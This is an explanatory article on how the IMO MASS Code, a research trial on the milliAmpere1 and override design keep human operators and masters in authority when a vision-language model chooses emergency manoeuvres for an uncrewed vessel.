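# Keeping human authority continuous when an AI system selects emergency manoeuvres on a vessel

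## Background: remotely supervised ships and emergency manoeuvres chosen by software

A remotely supervised ship steers itself for most of a voyage while people on land monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses the term maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) for any ship that can operate to some degree without human interaction. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* is the first international rulebook for such ships. It took effect on 1 July 2026 and is not yet mandatory.

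Few ships sail without a crew so far, though trials are multiplying, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Krogness's *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* describes two current vessels. The 24-metre Reach Remote 1 maps and inspects the seabed with nobody on board. The Marit can in principle cross the Oslofjord without a crew, but still carries two people who can take control, because final approval is still pending.

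It is hard to keep a human in charge when a ship meets a situation that nobody designed it for. A person ashore may need half a minute or more to understand what is happening and take over, and the ship has to do something in that time, even if it only stays where it is. Software therefore picks a short emergency manoeuvre. The designer has to allow this without creating a period in which no human has any authority over the ship.

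### How the parts fit together

The milliAmpere1, a five-metre research vessel in Norway, has all the parts of a remotely supervised ship on a small scale. In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) used it to test emergency manoeuvres chosen by an AI model. Their trial is the main worked example below.

The vessel's sensors are cameras, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and precise satellite positioning. Larger ships also receive other ships' radio broadcasts of their identity and position. An autonomous navigation system, software that can navigate the ship without human intervention, uses this data to choose a course and speed, then sends commands to the thrusters. A radio link, in this case 5G, carries video and status reports ashore and commands back to the vessel.

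People ashore can operate some or all of a ship's functions from a remote operations centre (ROC). The qualified person at the controls is called the remote operator. The survey company OMS Group opened one such centre in Singapore in September 2026, and employs certified ship's masters there to pilot its uncrewed vessels (MarineLink, *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore*, 2026). Operators increasingly watch several ships at once. In the setup that Krogness describes, the screens show only the most critical information until a ship runs into difficulty, then switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships have trouble at the same time, another crew ashore takes over some of them.

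The master is the one person responsible for the ship at a given time. Under IMO's Code the master may sit in a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. The master of an uncrewed ship is therefore normally ashore and can control it in real time only over the radio link.

### Inside and outside the ship's limits

Five terms describe what the ship can cope with and what happens when it can't. The examples are invented and all concern one small harbour ferry.

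| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain (ODD) | The conditions in which one system or function can operate as intended | The cameras can pick out small boats in daylight, with at least 500 metres' visibility |
| Operational envelope (OE) | The capabilities and limits of the whole ship | The ferry can cross in moderate wind, within radio coverage, with at least one working means of detecting boats |
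| Degraded state | A deviation from normal, such as one function leaving its ODD, while the ship as a whole can stay within its OE | Fog blinds the cameras, but the radar still detects boats, so the ferry carries on slowly |
| Fallback state | A predefined state the ship enters when it cannot stay within its OE | The radar fails too, and the ferry stops and holds position under a plan its designers tested beforehand |
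| Fallback manoeuvre | A short movement, or holding position, between an alert and the operator's takeover | With a strange object ahead, the ferry moves 20 metres to the left at very low speed while the operator takes over |

Station-keeping, which means holding position with the thrusters, is the obvious choice when in doubt. But Christensen and colleagues point out that stopping isn't always possible and can make matters worse, as when a vessel stops beside a burning boat and so stays close to the fire.

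"Fallback manoeuvre" is Christensen and colleagues' term. IMO uses the broader "fallback response" for everything the ship and its people do to enter a fallback state, stay in it safely and recover from it. Christensen and colleagues place the manoeuvre inside the fallback state, which does not fit well with the adopted Code. For example, a diver's flag in the water causes no fault on the ship and may take one function outside its ODD, which is only a degraded state. The ship may still need to move out of the way before anyone ashore has reacted. The definition in the table therefore depends on the alert and the takeover, whichever state the ship is in.

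### Why positions and speeds are not enough

Ordinary collision avoidance works on geometry. In one common method, the software simulates a small set of possible changes of course and speed. It gives each a penalty based on the risk of collision, any breach of the international collision regulations and the effort of the manoeuvre, then chooses the one with the lowest penalty. The software represents its surroundings as a list of objects with positions and speeds, which is the right representation for a ferry crossing another ship's path.

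A buoy flying a blue-and-white flag, the international signal for a diver below, appears on the software's list of objects as a single small, stationary item. A manoeuvre that passes five metres from the buoy incurs almost no penalty, even though the diver could be anywhere around it, under the surface. A burning boat poses the same problem. The list records it as an obstacle the size of its hull, but a gap wide enough to clear the hull may be far too narrow to avoid the heat and smoke.

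An object detector finds only the categories it was trained to recognise. Designers could train one to recognise divers' flags, and they probably should for known hazards, but they can't list every hazard in advance (a hand-painted keep-out sign, for example). A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and answers in text, is useful here because its training data from the internet includes a lot about flags, fires and signs that no maritime dataset contains.

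Christensen and colleagues showed 40 harbour scenes to 21 VLM configurations and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for identifying the hazard, explaining why it mattered and saying what to do about it. OpenAI's GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.96 on fires. The same configuration scored 0.62 on divers' flags, the highest score for that hazard; one model scored 0.07. The models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but these models handled divers' flags worst of all the hazards, even though the flags make the best case for using a VLM.

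There is also some evidence that ignoring the meaning of a scene leads to worse manoeuvres. In simulated runs on ten fire scenes, a vessel that kept its course ended up 4.3 metres closer to the fire on average after a minute, while the VLM's choices took it 3.5 metres further away. Keeping course is a much cruder rule than a real collision-avoidance system, and the researchers had added the fires to the pictures with an image generator. The result supports the argument about meaning, but it does not establish that a VLM would outperform the equipment on a working ship.

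### A diver's flag in the harbour

The researchers then ran the whole sequence on the water five times. The vessel was in a sheltered basin with docks on both sides and open water ahead. A blue buoy with a diver's flag floated to the right.

The process starts with an alert that the ship has met something outside its normal experience. The software takes a single camera image and draws up to fifteen short, numbered paths on it, all over open water. A vision-language model (VLM) acts as the selector, the software that picks one fallback manoeuvre from a set of permitted candidates. It can choose one of the paths or station-keeping. In the run described in detail, it took about 30 seconds to choose path 11, which went up the middle of the channel and to the left of the buoy. The vessel then set off along the path at one knot, roughly half a metre a second, while a screen ashore showed the choice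 and a brief explanation next to a map. The operator took control by moving the joystick and brought the vessel to a dock. The overall voyage plan stayed the same throughout.

All five operators docked safely, although three had never driven a boat and none had driven one remotely. This result is encouraging but limited, because the operators did not have to notice an alert while busy with nine other ferries, the job they were asked to imagine. Instead, a researcher raised the alert by hand, and the team led each operator to the controls only after the vessel had started its manoeuvre.

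### Where human authority can lapse

Human authority can fail at six points in this sequence.

1. No alert comes. An operator can't correct a situation that nobody has reported. Christensen and colleagues did build an automatic monitor, in which a VLM describes each camera image in one sentence and the software raises an alert if the sentence is unlike those for 1,000 ordinary scenes. It caught all ten test hazards, with false alarms on about 4% of ordinary images. Those hazards were things like a dock on fire or floating containers, though, and a flag that the sentence leaves out can't trigger anything. The model writing the sentences was OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 0.39 on the flag scenes.

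2. There is no time. At the vessel's normal speed of two knots, the selector's 30 seconds amount to about 31 metres of travel. The trial avoided this by starting from rest. Takeover time, the time from an alert until the operator is in control and understands the situation, comes out of the same budget.

3. The ship does not obey the command. The operator pushes the joystick and the vessel carries on with the software's manoeuvre, perhaps because the joystick signal passes through the same computer that has just frozen.

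4. The operator misreads the mode, meaning who or what is in control at that moment. Several people in the trial could not tell whether the software was acting or only making a suggestion. Someone who takes a manoeuvre for a suggestion may sit and wait for a chance to decline it.

5. The link drops. The master is still responsible for the ship and the operator is still at the controls, but nothing they do reaches the vessel.

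6. Control goes back to the software unnoticed. On the milliAmpere1 the operator's share of control grows while the joystick is in use. Once the joystick has been idle for a set time, the share shrinks again until the software has the vessel back. An operator who lets go so that the boat can drift to a stop may be giving it away. Control also returns to the software if the signal fails partway through the change.

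A crew that misreads a ship's control mode can mistake the result for a control failure. This happened on HMNZS Manawanui, a New Zealand navy ship that was surveying a reef off Samoa on 5 October 2024. The crew did not realise that the autopilot was still on. When the ship failed to respond to changes of direction, they concluded that the thruster controls had broken down, according to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Details from interim Court of Inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released* (2024). ABC News' *Crew mistakes caused the sinking of a New Zealand navy ship* reports that nobody checked that the ship was under manual control. In the timeline given in DCN's *Human error caused Manawanui loss*, the ship first struck the reef at about 18:17, at more than 10 knots, and the crew regained full control of its propulsion only at 18:27, when the autopilot was off. All 75 people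 got away safely, and the ship sank the next day.

The HMNZS Manawanui accident involved an ordinary autopilot and a crew standing next to the controls, with no radio link or AI. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025) lists twelve contributing factors, including training, procedures, supervision and haste, so a badly placed indicator does not fully explain the accident. A remote operator has less information than that crew, who could feel the ship speed up.

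### Three forms of human authority

The Manawanui's officers had the authority to command the ship and could have switched off the autopilot at any moment, but they still lacked full control for ten minutes after the first impact. "A human is in charge" can mean at least three different things.

A person can approve in advance what the software may do. IMO's Code applies this to the voyage plan, which the navigation system should not use or change without the master's approval. A list of permitted emergency manoeuvres extends the same idea to the minute after an alert. Approval in advance needs no radio link or quick reactions, but its value depends on how well the person giving it anticipated the emergency.

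A person can overrule the software while it acts, by cancelling a manoeuvre or directing the vessel another way. To do this, the person must know that something is happening and have a working control. A person can also take full control and steer, in which case the software adds no commands of its own until the person gives control back. This also requires understanding the scene, which is why IMO wants operators to have "ample time and sufficient information" before they assume responsibility. IMO's term "override" means taking over control of a function, and it covers both a brief correction and a complete takeover. The difference matters because an operator can sensibly stop a ship several seconds before being fit to steer it.

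A system can have any one of these without the others. If the link drops halfway through an approved manoeuvre, only the advance approval remains. An operator who has only a stop button, with software free to choose any path, can overrule the software but has approved nothing and can't steer clear of the buoy. If taking the helm at a centre requires a twenty-second login, the operator eventually gets full control but can't overrule anything during those twenty seconds.

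Whether human authority over an uncrewed ship can be continuous depends partly on how much weight advance approval carries. When the communications link fails, nobody ashore can overrule the software. If a master's earlier approval counts as a form of authority, a designer can claim that this authority continues through the outage, provided the software keeps strictly to what the master approved. A live human veto at every moment would require a person on board.

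## What the rules require and how to check it

IMO's Code provides for all three forms of authority, but its clauses contain almost no numbers, so whoever builds or assesses a system has to turn the clauses into tests.

### Which ships the Code covers, and how firmly

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code in May 2026 as resolution MSC.595(111). The Code covers only cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea. It applies where the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, finds that other rules are impracticable or insufficient. It does not cover high-speed cargo craft, warships or government ships on non-commercial service. A single autonomous or remotely operated function can bring a ship under the Code, even if a crew on board does everything else, but enhanced automation alone cannot.

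The Code does not cover the milliAmpere1, which is far too small, or harbour passenger ferries, which are not cargo ships. But the resolution invites governments to apply the Code, as far as practicable, to autonomous ships of less than 500 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume). Designers of small craft and ferries can still use the clauses as a checklist, but they need to ask their national authority which rules bind them.

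The Code is voluntary for now. Its provisions use "should", and governments can try it out before a mandatory version arrives. A flag state that follows it will still expect the ship to have a certificate, and the remote operations centre to have one for each ship it operates. The flag state can let an organisation it recognises issue the certificates. This is often a classification society, a private body that writes technical rules for ships and inspects them.

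Some of the Code's clauses are easier to waive than others. Part II contains principles for every ship, including those on fallback states, human oversight, software and the master. Part III covers particular functions such as navigation, and the flag state can agree to waive whole chapters of it, depending on what the ship does. The detailed override clause, 16.5, is in Part III. If a designer obtained a waiver for the navigation chapter, clause 8.7 in Part II would still require them to let operators "intervene and/or override the system, if required".

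### The timetable to a binding code

IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and to bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several governments' delegations called these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The committee kept its target but accepted that it may have to revisit it. The classification society DNV treats 2032 as the earliest possible date in *IMO MSC 111* (2026).

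Before then, governments and companies are supposed to collect data from ships in service, in what IMO calls an experience-building phase. In May, the committee's working group ran out of time to design this phase and passed the job to the next session, MSC 112, in December 2026. The group's draft instructions for that session also include a reporting template, a data repository and requests for IMO's specialist sub-committees to review the Code. They contain no amendment to the clauses on authority, so the May 2026 wording is the one to design for.

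Saudi Arabia proposed adding human-automation interaction to the Code, but IMO moved the proposal to the experience-building phase. The committee also saw no need, at this stage, for separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks. Anyone ordering a ship that will still be sailing in the 2040s should allow for new requirements in both areas.

### Degraded states and fallback states

As long as the ship stays within its OE, a function that leaves its ODD causes only a degraded state, which IMO counts as part of normal operation. Clause 8.4 requires a predefined fallback state only when the ship leaves its OE. If the situation exceeds what the fallback state can handle, the crew and operators turn to contingency plans. A ship that is outside its OE and has failed to reach a fallback state is in an "unsafe state".

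The designer's duties differ greatly between a degraded state and a fallback state. In a degraded state, operators should get an alert when a critical system leaves its ODD or is about to, but the Code does not require a predefined response. For a fallback state, the designer should have written down the response beforehand, assessed its risks and shown that it keeps the situation from getting worse.

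Whether the diver's flag puts the harbour ferry outside its OE depends on how the OE is worded. If the OE includes the condition "no swimmers or divers within 50 metres", the flag puts the ferry outside it and clause 8.4 applies in full. If the OE mentions only wind, visibility, traffic and radio coverage, the flag causes a degraded state at most, so a vague OE makes a system look easier to approve than it is.

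An assessor can test for this easily by giving two of the company's engineers the same twenty photographs of odd harbour scenes and asking each, separately, to sort them into normal, degraded and outside the OE. If the engineers disagree about more than one or two scenes, the OE needs rewriting.

Each autonomous system should also be able to detect whether it is within its operational design domain (ODD). This is difficult when recognising a hazard depends on knowing what an object means, as with the diver's flag, which signals that someone is underwater.

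(Clause 9.6 confuses things by using "fallback state" for operation at a reduced performance level, which sounds much more like a degraded state. The definitions and clauses 8.3 and 8.4 are more precise and make the better guide.)

### Seven clauses and how to check them

The table shortens IMO's wording. The checks are suggestions and not part of the Code.

| Clause | Requirement | A check |
|---|---|---|
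| 8.4 Fallback state | A ship that leaves its OE should enter a predefined fallback state and notify its crew and operators. The response should be testable and avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment. | Trigger each fallback state's entry condition on the real ship and compare its behaviour with the written response. |
| 8.7 Human oversight | Operators should have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation and take responsibility. The master should have the means to intervene. | Interrupt operators who are busy with other work. Time how long the slowest one needs to describe the scene correctly and steer, and compare this with how long the ship stays safe unaided. |
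| 10.7 Controllability of software | Operators should be able to verify what the software is doing at any time and to override it in a time frame that minimises risk. | Stop a trial at random moments and ask the operator what the software is doing and will do next. Compare the answers with the log. |
| 14.2 Master | One master at a time is responsible for the ship, and should be on board if anyone else is. | Pick ten random minutes from the log, including one during a change of master, and ask the company to name the master for each. |
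| 16.4.1 Voyage plan | The navigation system should not use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval. | Send the ship an altered plan that the master has not approved, and confirm that the ship rejects it. |
| 16.5 Override | Override should be possible from the places where a person can control navigation. The means should be simple, immediate and independent of the systems they control. | Freeze the navigation computer in the middle of a manoeuvre. Use the override from each place in turn and time the change in thrust. |
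| 18.2.5 Transfer of operation | Only one place should have control at a time, with a clear indication ashore and on board. The ship should never be out of control during a transfer. | Cut the power at the receiving console halfway through a transfer and find out who has the ship. |

Most of these checks need good records. The ship's systems should log enough data to reconstruct its operation, including automated decisions, and store it for at least 30 days. Transport Canada's *Tier I Policy Installation and Operation of Navigation Autonomous System Onboard Vessels* (2023) requires the vessel's representative to keep records of overrides by the master, technical problems and breaches of safety limits. A year without overrides should be interpreted carefully, because it could mean either that the software worked very well or that nobody was paying attention.

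### What "immediately" and "ample time" mean together

The clauses set three standards for time. Override should work "immediately" (16.5). Operators should be able to adjust or override the software "in a time frame that minimizes risk" (10.7). A person should have "ample time" before taking responsibility (8.7).

These standards are compatible only if an operator can interrupt the software immediately, even before they are ready to steer, and the ship then behaves acceptably until they are ready. A single red button that cancels the manoeuvre and puts the ship under full manual control within half a second would meet 16.5. But an operator who presses it after two seconds, on a hunch, would be steering in a situation they don't yet understand, which is hard to reconcile with 8.7. A button that stops the manoeuvre and holds position, with a separate action for taking the helm, would satisfy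 both clauses where holding position is safe.

The applicant and the flag state agree on evaluation criteria as part of the approval process, and these criteria should be numerical. An assessor should send back a test plan that copies the word "immediately" without giving a figure for it.

The most demanding sentence in 8.7.2 is that crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from an autonomous function, and that the takeover should not jeopardise what the function was doing. No uncrewed ship can meet this literally while its radio link is down, and an operator watching ten ferries would struggle to meet it even in good conditions. An assessor can still use it by asking the designers to list every period when it is not met, how long each one lasts and what protects the ship meanwhile; if they say there are none, they probably have not looked for them.

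### The master's position

The master stays responsible whatever the software is doing, though several masters may take turns during a voyage. A new master ashore should have enough time to understand the situation and become familiar with the ship before taking command. The company's safety procedures should preserve the master's "overriding authority", the old principle that the master makes the final decisions on safety.

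The person holding the joystick may not be the master. Since the Code has no separate provisions on delegation, the company has to decide what a remote operator may do without asking the master. Suppose the operator wants to stop a manoeuvre and the master, at the next desk, wants to let it finish. The sensible rule is that the operator may always stop the software first and explain afterwards, because the master can resume a stopped manoeuvre but cannot undo a collision. An assessor should check that this rule is written down and ask a few operators whether they know it.

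Liability for damage during a radio outage is a separate question, and IMO's Legal Committee has its own road map for autonomous ships. According to the IMO report, one government wanted the Code's preamble to stress liability, possibly including strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for the more autonomous ships.

The legal scholar Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, sees a contradiction in the Code. It defines an autonomous function as one that works without human intervention, yet requires human oversight of it, so she doubts whether a completely autonomous function can exist in practice. Friedman worked from a draft, but the adopted definition still includes the words "without human intervention". The contradiction seems milder than she suggests, because the definition covers only operation "under specified conditions",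 and even a lift that runs without human intervention has a stop button. Her doubt is more persuasive when applied to 8.7.2, since a function that needs someone always prepared to take over saves much less labour than the word "autonomous" implies.

Seaways' *MASS* describes the wish to stay alive and uninjured as a strong influence on how people behave at sea. A master ashore doesn't share the ship's danger and so lacks this motive, and no clause can supply it. This is a good argument for IMO's rule that the master should be on board whenever anyone else is.

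### The words "at all times"

Christensen and colleagues designed their system around a 2024 draft of the Code, which they quote as requiring that navigation automation be "capable of being overridden at all times". The adopted clause 16.5 omits "at all times" and calls for override to be possible from the "location(s) where control of navigation can be exercised".

A marked-up draft from February 2026 has both "at all times" and the phrase about locations in the same sentence. The draft appears in IACS's *Comments for consideration in the finalization of the MASS Code* (2026), which the international association of classification societies submitted together with Spain, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. By May, IMO had deleted "at all times" from that sentence, rather than replacing a strict rule with a looser one about locations.

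Similar words disappeared elsewhere in the navigation chapter. In the February draft, the system should provide a means to modify the voyage plan "at all times", and should alert the master "if at any time" circumstances made a deviation necessary. The adopted clauses have neither phrase. The deletions look like editorial tidying, but the committee's report gives no reason for them.

One legal effect of the deletion is that nobody can now argue from 16.5 alone that an uncrewed ship must accept an override during a radio outage. It is debatable whether a remote operations centre with a dead link is still a location where a person "can" control navigation. The old wording required something that an uncrewed ship could not deliver anyway.

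The designer's task is otherwise unchanged. The adopted Code keeps the February draft's wording that the means of override should be simple to operate, independent of the systems they control and immediate. The master is still responsible at all times, and operators should still always be prepared to take over. A system that did not respond to the override button for the first ten seconds of a manoeuvre would fail under both the draft and the adopted Code.

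Because the rules refer to locations, the override has to work from every place where anyone can steer the ship, and the assessor should check each one. The company should list these places, including the backup console, a second operations centre and any portable panel that technicians carry on board.

### What ordinary autopilots already have to do

Immediate manual control is an old requirement at sea. When a ship uses automatic steering in heavy traffic, poor visibility or other hazardous situations, SOLAS regulation V/24 requires that the crew be able to take manual control of the steering immediately. A responsible officer must make or supervise the change, and the crew must test the manual steering after prolonged use of the autopilot. The international performance standard for heading control systems, the formal name for autopilots, reportedly allows three seconds for the changeover.

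Three seconds is also a reasonable starting point for a remote override, though the radio link adds a delay that a switch on the bridge does not have. The measurement also needs a clear end point. On a vessel like the milliAmpere1, where the operator's share of control grows gradually, timing should stop when the software's share reaches zero, not when the boat first responds to the joystick.

A fast switch would not have helped the Manawanui's crew while they did not realise the autopilot was on, because the three seconds begin only when somebody decides to change over.

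Classification societies have their own rules and guidance for autonomous ships, and often use the term "minimum risk condition" for what IMO calls a fallback state, though the two may not match exactly. A project that works under both sets of rules should show which minimum risk condition corresponds to which fallback state, and an assessor should be suspicious of any condition or state without a counterpart. Societies revise their rules regularly, so the contract should name the edition.

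### Whether a short manoeuvre changes the voyage plan

Christensen and colleagues point out that their fallback manoeuvre never edits the voyage plan, so it should not need fresh approval from the master under 16.4.1. That is a fair reading, but under 16.4.4 the navigation system should also keep to the route within predefined limits of allowable deviation, and alert the master if circumstances require it to depart from the plan.

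A designer can use those limits to record the master's consent. If a manoeuvre can carry the ferry up to 30 metres off its route, the plan the master approves should allow 30 metres of deviation there. Where rocks lie 20 metres from the route, the limit has to be under 20 metres, and the software has to drop any manoeuvre that would exceed it. The master's approval of emergency manoeuvres then depends on where the ship is, instead of being general.

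### Whether a manoeuvre chosen on the spot is "predefined"

Clause 8.4.2 is the hardest for a VLM selector to satisfy. Under it, the conditions, actions and procedure for entering and recovering from a fallback state should be "predefined and able to be tested". In the milliAmpere1 trial, the software drew path 11 from a camera image after the alert, so nobody knew beforehand that the vessel would take it.

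This arguably still counts, because IMO requires predefined actions and a predefined procedure, not one fixed movement. The ship's certificate comes with a record that lists the entry conditions and the response for each fallback state, with an order of priority if there are several. A designer could enter this response: "Take one of at most fifteen paths, all over open water, none longer than 20 metres, at no more than one knot, or hold position." Conventional responses also leave much to be decided at the time. A ship that holds position continuously adjusts its thrust to wind and current, and a ship that heads for a waiting area has to avoid whatever traffic it meets on the way. The Code is also meant to be technology-neutral, so using a VLM is not in itself a reason for refusal.

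The choice between paths may decide whether somebody gets hurt. One path passes well to the left of the buoy, and another may go over the diver. Under 8.4.3, the predefined response should avoid harm to human life, and a designer who has fixed only the length and speed of the paths has not shown that it will. IMO also intends fallback states for "failures or conditions identified at the design stage", but a VLM is used to cope with hazards that nobody identified at that stage.

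Testing is also difficult because a VLM can give different answers to the same picture. Christensen and colleagues therefore took the majority of three answers when they compared its choices with people's. Clause 5.2 requires an additional survey of the ship for a major software modification, which can include an update that affects a system's compatibility, security or stability. The designer should therefore insist on a frozen version of the model rather than one that its supplier updates over the internet without notice. Software decisions should also be explainable. The selector gives a brief reason for its choice, but the same model generates that reason, which may not be what determined the choice.

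On balance, the case for the selector holds only if every path on the list is safe, whichever one the VLM picks. The assessor should check whether the worst path the software could offer in a given scene would be acceptable. If so, the response is in effect predefined, and the VLM only chooses the best of several acceptable paths. The milliAmpere1 did not meet this standard for the diver's flag. Its filters kept the paths on open water, but the vessel depended on the VLM's choice to stay well away from where a diver might be.

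A designer can also avoid the problem by letting the VLM act only in degraded states, while the ship is still within its OE. The formal fallback state would then be something simple, such as station-keeping, and clause 8.4.2 would apply only to that. This suits the diver's flag case, where nothing on the ship has failed, and is probably easier to get approved on a first ship. The VLM's manoeuvres would still have to meet the clauses on oversight and override, and under 16.4.3 an action to avoid a collision should not create another intolerable risk.

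The arrangement is open to abuse because relabelling a manoeuvre does not make it safer, so the assessor should ask for the same evidence about the worst path under either label. The arrangement also does not help a ship beside a burning boat, where station-keeping is dangerous. The ship should have more than one independent fallback state where the risk assessment requires it. A second one might be a slow retreat along the track the ship has just covered, since it has at least been through that water safely once.

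## Restricting the software to manoeuvres approved in advance

The list of permitted manoeuvres is the first safeguard to design, before the override and the operator's screens, because a poor choice by the AI system does little harm if every manoeuvre on the list is acceptable.

A short list also makes it possible to check the system. Christensen and colleagues call the selector on the milliAmpere1 Semantic Lookout. For one harbour scene, an assessor can go through all sixteen of its possible outcomes (fifteen paths and station-keeping) in a few minutes, which nobody could do for a model that was free to set rudder and thrust. The VLM's choice reaches the vessel only as a number, so even a nonsensical answer can't produce a movement that isn't on the list. This protection is useful because the model reads signs, and anyone could paint one that it mistakes for an instruction.

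Under clause 7.10 of IMO's Code, designers should eliminate hazards through inherently safe design wherever possible and mitigate the others. Removing a dangerous path from the approved list eliminates a hazard, whereas telling the VLM to avoid that path only mitigates it. But a short list may leave out the one manoeuvre that would have helped.

### What belongs on the list

The choice of manoeuvres depends first on how the ship handles. The milliAmpere1 has four thrusters that swivel, so it can hold position and move slowly along a short path. A cargo ship with a single propeller and a rudder can hardly steer at one knot and drifts when it stops. The planner in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019; COLREGs are the international collision regulations) builds its candidate manoeuvres from a mathematical model of the vessel and a set of possible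 accelerations, so the vessel should be able to follow all of them. Semantic Lookout uses straight lines, which suit a small boat starting from rest but not a ship that needs several hundred metres to turn.

Distance, speed and duration depend on each other. At one knot, a 20-metre path takes 39 seconds. If the operator needs a minute to take over, the vessel spends the last 21 seconds waiting at the far end. The designer therefore has to check that the vessel can wait at each endpoint, which is a stricter test than whether it can pass through.

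At one knot instead of the usual two, the boat hits anything in its way with a quarter of the energy, but current affects a slower vessel more. A boat limited to one knot through the water can't follow a straight path across a one-knot current, because it would have to point directly into the current to cancel the drift. The limit should therefore apply to speed over the ground, with enough thrust in reserve to counter the current.

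Semantic Lookout sets no time limit on the manoeuvre, which ends when the operator takes over or the alert clears. The alert could clear while the danger remains. For example, if the ferry turns away from the diver's flag, the flag may leave the camera's view. If that clears the alert, the ferry might return to its planned route, straight past the buoy.

Self-driving vehicles have a similar gap. According to *Automated vehicles* (2026), regulations and standards mostly don't specify what should happen after a vehicle reaches its minimal risk condition, usually a standstill. One EU regulation, however, allows a fully automated vehicle to leave that state only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause is gone. For a ship, requiring the operator's confirmation seems safer, because the software can't confirm much about a hazard it can no longer detect.

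### From one camera image to fifteen paths

Semantic Lookout makes a new list after each alert, using a single image from a forward-facing camera.

1. An image-recognition network called eWaSR labels every pixel as water or not water, which gives the water mask. The software counts a narrow strip along the bottom of the image as water in any case, so that paths can connect to the hull.
2. For every water pixel, the software calculates the distance to the nearest pixel that isn't water.
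3. It lays out straight lines on the water's surface. They all start at the bow and end somewhere in a fan-shaped area ahead.
4. It works out where points along each line appear in the image, using the known position and optics of the camera.
5. It drops every line that fails the gating condition below or whose endpoint lies outside the image.
6. From the remaining lines it selects up to fifteen whose endpoints are well spread across the image, then draws and numbers them. The number 0 stands for station-keeping.

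The gating condition is:

W(uₖ) = 1 and D(uₖ) ≥ dₘᵢₙ, for every k from k₀ to N

Here uₖ is the pixel where the k-th point of the path appears. The count starts at k₀, the first point the camera can see, because the stretch just under the bow may be out of view. N is the last point. W is 1 for water and 0 for anything else. D is the distance, in pixels, to the nearest pixel that isn't water, and dₘᵢₙ is the smallest distance allowed, which Christensen and colleagues set at 40 pixels. One bad point is enough to remove a path, so a path is removed even if 19 of its 20 points have plenty of room and only the last appears too close to a buoy, at 38 pixels.

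Neither the filter nor the final selection in step 6 accounts for what the objects mean. The selection depends only on how far apart the endpoints are, so it can drop the path an experienced skipper would have picked, though it will often keep a similar one.

### One call to the model

The VLM receives a written instruction and the picture with the numbered paths, but no chart, radar picture or wind reading. It returns three statements of at most fifteen words each (what matters in the scene, why it matters for safety, and what to do), the number of its choice and a confidence between 0 and 1. The confidence has no effect on the manoeuvre, so a choice made with a confidence of 0.1 goes ahead like any other.

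The researchers instructed the model to prefer 0 when uncertain. They also tried a neutral instruction and a "proactive" one, which was to take a numbered path whenever one was clearly safe. With the proactive wording, GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting chose something that people found acceptable in 59% of scenes, down from 68%. That is a small difference on 40 scenes, but a designer should still freeze the instruction along with the model and repeat the tests after changing either.

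As written, the published algorithm clips the model's number to the permitted range, so an output of 23 would become path 15, which the model did not select. The format check may catch such an output first. It would be safer to reject any number that isn't on the list and hold position.

The software uses the vessel's satellite position to fix the paths in world coordinates at the moment of the alert. If the vessel drifts three metres while the VLM is working, the paths stay where the image showed open water. A path-following controller then steers the vessel along the chosen path at one knot. The controller counts a waypoint as reached when the vessel is within 7.5 metres of it. That tolerance is large for a 20-metre path, so an assessor should check where the vessel ends up.

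### When holding position is the wrong default

Semantic Lookout falls back on station-keeping in four cases:

- The call to the VLM times out or returns an error. The vessel holds position and the software notifies the remote operations centre.
- The answer is not in the required format. The response is the same.
- No path passes the filter. The response is again the same.
- Repeated calls produce no majority. The vessel holds position. This case arises only in the offline tests, which took a vote of three, because the live system makes a single call. A working system that used voting should send a notification here too.

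Christensen and colleagues' own data can be used to test this default. They showed each of their 40 scenes to at least eleven people, who marked every option they found acceptable. At least 60% of them accepted station-keeping in 18 scenes: seven of the ten with signs, six of the ten with fires, four of the ten with a person in the water and one of the ten with a diver's flag. The researchers recorded "none acceptable" as a vote for station-keeping, which tends to inflate the count.

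These people were judging a still photograph and comparing station-keeping with a choice of clear paths. When the VLM has failed, the real alternative to station-keeping is an arbitrarily chosen path. Station-keeping is probably still the best single default for a small boat in a sheltered basin, but it is a weak default for a ship that operates in a wider range of places.

The cause of the failure can also make it unsafe for the vessel to stay where it is. Thick smoke from a fire may hide the water from the camera, so that no path passes the filter and the vessel waits beside the fire. If the vessel reaches the VLM over the internet, one network fault can block both the model's answer and the notification that no answer arrived.

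A fairway, the marked channel that larger ships follow, is also a bad place to stop, because a deep-draught ship coming up behind may have no room to go around the stationary vessel.

Wind and current make stopping risky even in open water. Johansen, Perez and Cristofaro, in *Ship Collision Avoidance and COLREGS Compliance using Simulation-Based Control Behavior Selection*, simulated a ship overtaking a slower one while two vessels approached from each side. The algorithm would have stopped the ship and waited if it had ignored the wind. When it accounted for drift from a side wind of five metres a second, it no longer rated stopping as safe and made two turns to starboard (the right) instead. Stopping in this simulation meant zero propulsion. Station-keeping resists drift, but only up to the force the thrusters can produce, so the designer should measure that limit and write it into the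 OE.

The collision regulations don't define a fallback state that stays safe indefinitely either, though planning software in some other fields can aim for one, and *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* (2024) concludes that its emergency manoeuvres can't be verified as minimising risk. Even on the road, a standstill is not automatically safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) notes that a minimal risk condition does not count as a safe state if its risk exceeds the accepted threshold. IMO sets a similar test in clause 8.4.4, under which being in a fallback state should not result in an intolerable risk.

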